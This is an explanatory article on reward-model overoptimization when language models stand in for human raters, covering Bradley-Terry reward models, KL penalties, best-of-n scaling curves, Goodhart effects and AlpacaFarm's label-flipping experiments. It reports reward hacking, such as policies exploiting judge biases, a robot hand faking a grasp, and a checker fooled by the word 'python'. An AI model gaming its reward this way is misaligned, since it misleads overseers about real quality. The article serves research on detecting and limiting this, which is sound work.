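# Overoptimization Against Simulated Annotators: When Training on a Language Model's Judgments Stops Pleasing People

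## How a language model stands in for human raters, and what overoptimization means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of a model's responses, a separate model learns to predict which response they will choose, and further training steers the language model toward responses that this predictor scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and remains one stage in training chat assistants. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now often have another language model compare the responses instead. Anthropic named this variant reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022.

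Overoptimization can occur in both variants. The training score keeps rising, but past some point the responses get worse by the standard the score is meant to measure. When the rater is a language model, this can happen because the predictor predicts the simulated rater's judgments incorrectly, or because those judgments differ from people's.

### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their setup is a simple example of each step. In one post, a twenty-year-old man writes that he has his first date the next day. The couple will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and wants to know what to bring and what to do. This post is the prompt, $x$. A response, $y$, is a summary of fewer than 48 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and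 write).

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is a rule for producing responses. It assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible summary $y$ of the post $x$. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned it to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. For the beach post, this starting policy produced a serviceable summary that covered the poster's date at the beach with a girl he had met a few days earlier and his question about what to bring. The summary from a policy trained through the whole pipeline also included that this was his first ever date, that they would cycle, and that he was nervous.

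When a rater sees those two summaries side by side and picks the fuller one, that choice is a preference label. OpenAI released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons, and from here on those comparisons are the pipeline's only source of information about what people prefer.

To turn labels into something a policy can maximize, developers build a reward model. They take a copy of the language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number $r(x,y)$, and fit it to the labels. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

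$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the rater picks $y_1$, a lead of three points means 95%, and a tie means even odds. For each labelled pair, fitting minimizes the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

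If the reward model scores the fuller beach summary one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that summary one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the update moves the scores toward the opposite order. The formula uses only the difference between the scores. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons therefore never fix the absolute level of the scores, so a reward of 4 means nothing until one knows what rewards other responses to the same prompt receive.

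The reward model can score summaries that no rater has seen, so the policy can now train with nobody in the loop. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a summary of the beach post, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy's parameters so that summaries with better-than-expected scores become more likely, while limiting how far any single update can go. The same happens for thousands of other posts. The quantity that the policy maximizes is not quite the reward model's score, because Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

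$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If training makes a summary 100 times more likely, the logarithm is 4.6, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 that summary loses 0.46 points. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into a single way of writing. It also keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

Best-of-n sampling gets higher scores without changing the policy. The starting policy writes, say, sixteen summaries of the beach post, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

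### Two places for a simulated annotator

A language model can replace the human labellers, or it can also replace the reward model and score responses itself. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google tried both, partly on the same collection of Reddit posts.

To label each pair of summaries, the researchers gave an off-the-shelf language model instructions, the post and both summaries, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" or "2". These probabilities form a graded label, such as 0.6 against 0.4. Language models tend to favour a response in a particular position, so the researchers ran every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. They then fitted a reward model to these labels and trained the policy against it, just as they would with labels from human raters.

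For direct scoring, they dropped the reward model. During training, a language model rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of those ratings weighted by their probabilities,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x),$$

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Lee and colleagues' reason was that reward models go stale. A reward model learns from responses that the initial policy wrote, and as training proceeds the policy writes things that look less and less like them. A judge that reads each response afresh has no such training set to fall behind. The price is a call to a language model for every response, and the researchers used a smaller judge here to save computing costs.

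Direct scoring has since spread to tasks where no simple rule can check the answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes asking a language model to compare the policy's answer with a reference answer, and reports experiments in which the judge provides the only reward. Some developers have the judge use a rubric, a weighted checklist written for the prompt.

Simulated annotators cost far less than human ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a single human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. Simulated annotators are also faster. The training set for Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project took thousands of hours of labellers' time. A language model is also more consistent than a group of people. Even the researchers on that project agreed with each other on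 only 73% of comparisons.

Consistency can also mean repeating the same errors, though. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data the reverse. Collecting more labels tends to average out noise but doesn't remove bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that judges favor longer answers and models similar to themselves. A policy can easily learn to write longer answers.

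### Overoptimization as a curve

To see overoptimization one has to plot quality against how hard the training has pushed. The usual measure of the push is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is the average, on a logarithmic scale, of how much more likely training has made each response drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. It is also the average of the logarithm in the PPO penalty above, which is why people call that term a KL penalty.

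The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling can be calculated directly as $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. It is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used up to 60,000 samples, which is still only about 10 nats. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect. KL is therefore reasonable for comparing runs of the same method but poorly suited to comparing PPO with best-of-n.

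The quality measure on the vertical axis is often a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's response beats one from a fixed reference. Parity is 50%. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate, the figure was 43%. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, also computed win rates with simulated annotators. The two kinds of win rate can look identical, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether people or simulated annotators made the comparisons.

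Stiennon and colleagues measured overoptimization with human raters. They trained several policies against the same early reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were inversely related to human preferences.

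Human labels are too expensive for repeating this experiment hundreds of times, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, fitted smaller reward models to those labels, and optimized against the smaller models. The smaller model's score, called the proxy reward, kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score followed a simple function of KL closely enough that the researchers could predict it.

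Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, which it resembles. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on both old and new prompts, but the proxy reward no longer tracks the goal.

### Reward-model error and annotator mismatch

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment measures only the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from. Their setup treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition, so it cannot measure a mismatch between those labels and what people actually want. That omission becomes a practical problem when a language model does the labelling in real training.

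Xia and colleagues supply notation for it. Let $g$ be the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\tilde g$ the probability that the simulated annotator does. They speak of bias wherever the two differ. The reward model implies a probability of its own through the Bradley-Terry formula; call it $\hat g$. Its total distance from people then splits into two parts:

$$\hat g - g \;=\; \underbrace{(\hat g - \tilde g)}_{\text{reward-model error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\tilde g - g)}_{\text{annotator mismatch}}$$

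Some invented numbers show why the split matters. Suppose that late in training, the policy pads its summary of the beach post with cheerful detail. The reward model gives the padded version an 85% chance of beating the plain one, the simulated annotator gives it 70%, and people would choose it 40% of the time. Researchers who check the policy with the simulated annotator will find 15 points of reward-model error, but they may well keep training because the policy still wins comfortably. This check won't reveal the other 30 points of error, so they won't know that people would choose the plain version more often.

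More simulated labels or a larger reward model will tend to reduce reward-model error, but they don't reduce annotator mismatch. They can even move the reward model further from people's preferences, because the two terms may have opposite signs and partly cancel, and copying the annotator more faithfully removes that cancellation. Random label noise, by contrast, doesn't change which response is favoured. Flipping a fixed share of labels only moves every probability toward one half, so Dubois and colleagues treat a noisy annotator and its noise-free version as having the same underlying preferences.

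*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats the difference between the true objective and the training reward as a single "proxy gap". But its description of AI feedback covers both reward-model error and annotator mismatch. It describes the policy's target as a compression of another model's approximation of human values. Reward-model error arises in the compression, and annotator mismatch arises in the approximation.

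When a language model judge scores responses directly, no reward model is fitted to its judgments. Any gap between its scores and human preferences is therefore annotator mismatch, which better fitting cannot reduce. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the usual overoptimization pattern in this setting. With judges that do not reason before answering, the training judge's rewards rise while those from a stronger gold judge start to fall. This is good evidence that the policy is exploiting the training judge. But the measured gap is between two language models, so any preference they share that people lack would not show up in it.

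What an experiment can detect thus depends on who gives the training signal and who scores the result:

| Experiment | Training reward | Who scores the result | Gap it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reward model fitted to human labels | People | Reward-model error |
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model fitted to a gold model's labels | The gold model | Reward-model error |
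| Lee and colleagues, labelling | Reward model fitted to AI labels | People | Both gaps, added together |
| Lee and colleagues, direct scoring | Judge | People | Annotator mismatch |
| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* | Judge | A gold judge | Difference between two judges |

Measuring annotator mismatch directly requires human ratings, ideally of the same pairs that the simulated annotator has labelled. Xia and colleagues estimate it from a small human-labelled set, and reweight the pairs to resemble the responses of interest, since an annotator that agrees with people about ordinary summaries may disagree with them about summaries from a heavily trained policy. Human raters also make mistakes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

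## Why a judge's score can rise while human approval falls

Optimizing against an imperfect judge lowers human approval only when it favours the judge's errors over real quality. This can happen because a few errors are very large or because the errors depend on what the policy writes. If the errors are random, more optimization still improves the output for people, though by less than the scores suggest.

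### Random error slows improvement without reversing it

Suppose a judge's score is the value people place on a response plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so best-of-16 sampling raises the judge's score by about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Value and error contribute equally to a high score on average, so the value people place on the response rises by 1.25. Best-of-1024 sampling raises the score by 4.6 and the value by 2.3.

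Gao and colleagues prove the general rule. If human value $V$ and error $X$ are independent, normal and centred on zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the fraction is one tenth. Best-of-16 then raises the judge's score by 5.6 and human value by only 0.56. A developer who trusted the score would greatly overestimate the improvement, but would still have no reason to stop.

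A constant error does even less damage. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a judge that adds the same amount to every response's score still ranks the responses correctly, so best-of-n sampling picks the same winner.

### Rare, large errors

Suppose that human value ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and that one response in a thousand contains a phrase that adds 10 points to the judge's score but nothing to human value. A single response has an average value of 0.5. Picking the response the judge scores highest out of 45 raises this to 0.96, because the phrase seldom appears in so few responses. Among 1,800 responses, the phrase appears at least once 83% of the time. The judge then picks a response that contains it but is often otherwise ordinary, and average human value falls to 0.70. With 100,000 responses, the average recovers to 0.99, because about a hundred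 contain the phrase and the judge picks the best of them.

Heavy-tailed errors can prevent this recovery, because an even rarer phrase may add far more points. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of human value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average human value of responses above a score threshold returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

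They also show that a KL penalty may fail to prevent this. Take an error that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. A policy could behave as before 99.9% of the time and otherwise write responses with errors above 10,000. Its average score would rise by about 15 points. The starting policy writes such responses once in a trillion draws, so the KL divergence is roughly

$$0.001 \times \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

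If the error were normal with standard deviation 1, the same 15-point rise from error alone would require at least $15^2/2 = 112.5$ nats. Best-of-n sampling would need about a trillion samples to find one such response, so it can't take this shortcut. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the best-of-n score grows no faster than a power of $\log n$.

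If a judge's errors are independent of a response's human value, selecting for high scores can't push average value below where it started, however heavy the errors' tails, because a response's chance of selection still rises with its value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a negative correlation between score and value among the top-scoring responses when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the value, but in that case value is only falling back toward its starting level. Training can make a policy worse than it was at the start only if the error depends on the response's quality or on features that affect it.

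Real reward models don't seem to have heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and his co-authors used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raised the average score by only 0.026. They conclude that dependence between error and value probably explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed, though they acknowledge that a better search might find heavier tails. An LLM judge that rates responses from 1 to 10 can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its scores are bounded.

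### Errors that depend on the response

Normal scores can also produce a decline if bad responses have more variable scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Let the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

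$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 90 samples. Beyond that, the highest-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be incorrect.

Yano and his co-authors tested six reward models on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. In some settings accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ increased. The researchers could check the answers, so this is strong evidence that overoptimization isn't an artefact of using one model to grade another, though it concerns correctness rather than human preference.

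For preferences, a more relevant case is a feature that the judge always rewards but people like only up to a point. Let $x$ be the amount of cheerful detail in a summary. The judge's score is $x$, and the human value is

$$h(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{8}$$

Suppose the starting policy's summaries all have $x$ between 0 and 3. Human value rises with $x$ over that range, so people and the judge rank every pair alike. As training pushes $x$ higher, human value peaks at 2 when $x = 4$, then falls. At $x = 8$ human value is back to zero, but the judge's score is twice what it was at $x = 4$. The judge agrees with people on half of all pairs when the policy's summaries are spread evenly between $x = 2$ and $x = 6$, and on none when they all lie between $x = 5$ and $x = 8$.

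A developer who tested this judge on the starting policy's summaries would measure 100% agreement with people. Comparing more of those summaries wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge and people disagree only about summaries that the policy has not yet written.

Something similar may happen with real judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing to match a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, then used them to train policies. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the immediate-answer judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge.

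The gold judge also answered without reasoning first, which could have favoured judges that did the same. Comparing two reasoning judges avoids that difference in format. One such comparison used a 4-billion-parameter judge before and after training raised its accuracy from 60% to 83%. The policy trained with the more accurate version did better at first, reaching a gold rating of 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the original version.

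A judge can also have high average agreement with people and still misrank the responses most likely to be selected. Suppose a judge ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the order within the top 5%. It would get only 0.25% of random pairs wrong, but best-of-50 would pick from that top 5% about 92% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how true quality varies with score rank.

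### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of people, plotted its gold score against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, they fitted

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

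for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization erodes it.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the heights:

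| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance where the gain peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

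The earlier formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling comes from the ranks of responses. Let $u$ be a response's rank by proxy score, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary responses have evenly distributed ranks, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. Therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1} \log(nu^{n-1})\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Going from 16 samples to 1,024 increases $d$ only from 1.35 to 2.44. The formula assumes no two responses tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can overstate the true divergence. In the extreme case, a policy that always writes the same response has a KL divergence of zero regardless of the number of samples.

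The example with cheerful detail gives the same formula as the best-of-n curve. Suppose that $x$ initially follows a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so nearly all summaries lie between 0 and 3. The cheapest way to raise the average, in KL terms, is to shift the whole distribution upward. A shift of $s$ costs $2s^2$ nats, so $s = d/\sqrt{2}$, and average human value changes by

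$$0.625\,s - \frac{s^2}{8} = d(0.44 - 0.0625\,d)$$

The peak comes at a KL divergence of 12.5 nats. Best-of-n would need about 700,000 samples to reach that, but reinforcement learning can go much further. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall with open models and plotted PPO runs out to a KL divergence of 150.

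In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had lower values of $\beta$, so gold scores held up better under heavy optimization against them. Larger policies gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because it did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

One riddle from the best-of-n experiment illustrates both reward-model error and a possible annotator mismatch. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the selected answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, which the small reward model scored far higher but the gold model scored −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, though most people would surely disagree that it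 was better than the sponge.

### Kinds of Goodhart effect

*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. A regressional effect occurs when the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. The simplest case is a proxy that equals the goal plus independent normal error. An extremal effect occurs when optimization moves into a range where the correlation no longer holds, as happens in the cheerful-detail example once $x$ passes 4. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their curves mainly to extremal effects, which they associate with $\beta$. They interpret the difference between $\alpha$ and the steeper slope of the proxy score as regressional.

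A causal effect occurs when the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but lengthening an answer need not make it more informative. In an adversarial effect, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Wang and colleagues instead classify exploits by their targets, which range from a response's surface features to the judge itself and the software environment around it.

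Whether fresh labels help depends on the source of the error. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of splitting training into $k$ rounds and fitting a new reward model before each one. If each round covers a distance $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. But this assumes the new labels come from the standard that defines success. If a simulated annotator always favours more cheerful detail, its new labels will too.

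### Revisions to the curves

The reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines algorithms that train a policy directly on preference pairs. The formula fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, GPT-4 made the comparisons, so these win rates also measure a model's preferences. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

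*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes three possible shapes besides the rise and fall, which are steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Its theorem is that the true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n, for any bounded measure of true quality. This is too general, because the example with the rare phrase has two turning points, a peak near 45 samples and a trough near 1,800. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

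Khalaf and his co-authors use the single turning point to choose the best number of samples, given some responses with both proxy and true scores. They suggest that an LLM judge could supply the true scores. The method would then find the peak in the judge's approval, which may come later than the peak in people's approval.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a clean formula. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can improve the average gold reward by more than

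$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget is the limit at first. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the ceiling only slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

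They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxy reward models and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. Each proxy's best gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$, even with noisy labels. They have not yet tested the prediction with human preferences or by training a policy. If a simulated annotator supplies the comparisons, the formula limits only improvement as judged by that annotator, and people's approval could peak much earlier.

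## Reproducing overoptimization by adding noise to simulated labels

Simulated annotators are useful for studying overoptimization only if policies trained on their labels go wrong in much the same way as policies trained on human labels. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues ran the same training methods on both kinds of label. The overoptimization curves from simulated labels resembled those from human labels only after the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the simulated labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes random flipping as a standard protocol meant to represent human labels that are noisy, subjective or contradictory, although random flips imitate only the noise.

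### The three conditions in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply before paying for human feedback. Its models are very weak by today's standards. The policy was Meta's LLaMA 7B, released in 2023. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 demonstrations, had it write two responses to each of 10,000 further instructions, and collected a preference label for each pair. They then fitted a reward model to the labels and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on the best-of-n winners.

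They did this with three sources of labels. The first was a group of 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 candidates because they agreed most with the researchers' own judgments.

The second was a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Five were prompts to GPT-4, four were prompts to ChatGPT and four were prompts to Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and in the examples they included, and two told GPT-4 to favour long or short responses. The researchers then replaced half of the pool's labels with random ones, which flipped about 25% of all labels and halved the cost of labelling.

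The third source was a single GPT-4 prompt with no randomness in its sampling and no flips.

The researchers measured win rates by comparing each policy's responses with Davinci003's. They used the same source for these judgments as for the training labels, but left out the label flips when that source was the annotator pool.

| Source of labels | Who scores the policy | Variability of labels | Win rate as the reward model's score rises |
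|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.35 | Rises, then falls |
| Pool with 25% flips | Pool without flips | 0.43 (0.26 without flips) | Rises, then falls |
| One GPT-4 prompt | The same prompt | 0.10 | Keeps rising |

Variability here is how often one label disagrees with the majority of three other labels from the same source.

Agreement with people does not explain the difference between the curves. The pool without flips matched the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, a fourth person matched it on 66%, and one GPT-4 prompt matched it on 68%. Flipping a quarter of the pool's labels should cut its agreement to about 57.5%, yet those labels produced the curve that looked most like the human one. A researcher choosing a simulator by its agreement with people could easily have picked a single GPT-4 prompt and concluded that optimization can safely continue much longer than it can.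 The GPT-4 condition also made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, but the human results contradicted this.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that people's inconsistency degrades the reward model and so contributes to overoptimization. To see whether the random label flips or the variety of annotators mattered in the noisy pool, they repeated the best-of-n experiment with and without each. Neither the pool nor the single GPT-4 prompt showed a decline without flips. With flips, the pool showed a decline, and the single prompt seemed to show a weaker one. The flips therefore mattered more than the variety of annotators.

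### What flipping does to a preference

Suppose an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, and someone then flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The final label favours $y_1$ if the annotator chose $y_1$ and the label survived, or if the annotator chose $y_2$ and the label flipped:

$$p' = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

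Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, every preference moves halfway toward even odds. A 90/10 preference becomes 70/30, and a 60/40 preference becomes 55/45. The favoured response stays the same as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so the researchers could leave the flips out of the scoring without changing which model ranks higher.

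However, the preference becomes harder to detect. Among $n$ labels for a close pair, the share favouring $y_1$ has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so halving the lead quadruples the number of labels needed to distinguish it from chance. In general, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number needed by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The table applies this formula to the flip rates that Dubois and colleagues tried.

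| Flip rate | 90/10 becomes | 60/40 becomes | Clean labels that 10,000 labels are worth, for near ties | Decline under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90/10 | 60/40 | 10,000 | No |
| 17.5% | 76/24 | 56.5/43.5 | 4,225 | No |
| 25% | 70/30 | 55/45 | 2,500 | Yes |
| 35% | 62/38 | 53/47 | 900 | Yes |

Flipping labels increases the number needed by a larger factor for clear preferences than for near ties, because it also makes the labels for clear preferences more variable. With 25% of labels flipped, a 90/10 pair needs about nine times as many labels, although it needed far fewer than a near tie to begin with.

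Random flips can make a policy worse because the reward model turns random labels into fixed errors. Independent random error in a judge's score would only slow improvement. Suppose that 100 pairs differ in some irrelevant feature, such as whether the response opens with a question. By chance alone, about 55 of the labels will typically favour one side, with or without flips. The flips reduce a real 60/40 preference to 55/45, which makes the accidental pattern as large as the real preference. Once the reward model has learned this pattern, it gives the same undeserved bonus to every response that opens with a question, and a policy can learn to open with questions to get it.

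Experiments without a fitted reward model support this explanation. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, mostly for tasks such as mathematics and programming where a checker scores each answer. If the checker flips its verdict at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, which mostly just slows training. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% without flips. When Egashira and colleagues instead made the checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% rather than 85.6%.

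A Llama model in the first experiment collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, so random errors are not always harmless. But Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. A reward model fitted to flipped labels contains errors that a policy can trigger.

Flipping labels also shrinks the differences between the reward model's scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 90/10 preference corresponds to a score difference of 2.2 and a 70/30 preference to one of 0.85. A KL penalty that suits one set of labels may therefore be far too strong for another. Dubois and colleagues settled on a coefficient of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. They attributed the change partly to the scale of the rewards, though flips alone couldn't account for a tenfold difference.

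### How much the match with human labels proves

Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced overoptimization. The noisy pool's curve therefore resembles the human one partly because they selected the rate for that effect. The resemblance shows that one can tune a simulator to overoptimize, which is useful for testing remedies, but it is weaker evidence about why human labels lead to overoptimization.

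The variability figures offer a further check. With 25% flips the pool's variability is 0.43, which is higher than people's 0.35, so a lower rate would have matched people better. A simple model gives an idea of how much lower. Suppose that an annotator picks the more popular response in every pair with the same probability $p$. The majority of three labels picks it with probability $q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, and a further label disagrees with that majority with probability

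$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

The pool's variability of 0.26 implies that $p$ is about 0.80. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers $p$ to 0.65, for which the formula gives a variability of 0.43, matching the researchers' measurement. Human variability of 0.35 implies a $p$ of about 0.73, which the pool would reach with a flip rate of only 11%. If annotators instead choose at random on roughly half of the pairs and are unanimous on the rest, the flip rate needed to match human variability is 15%.

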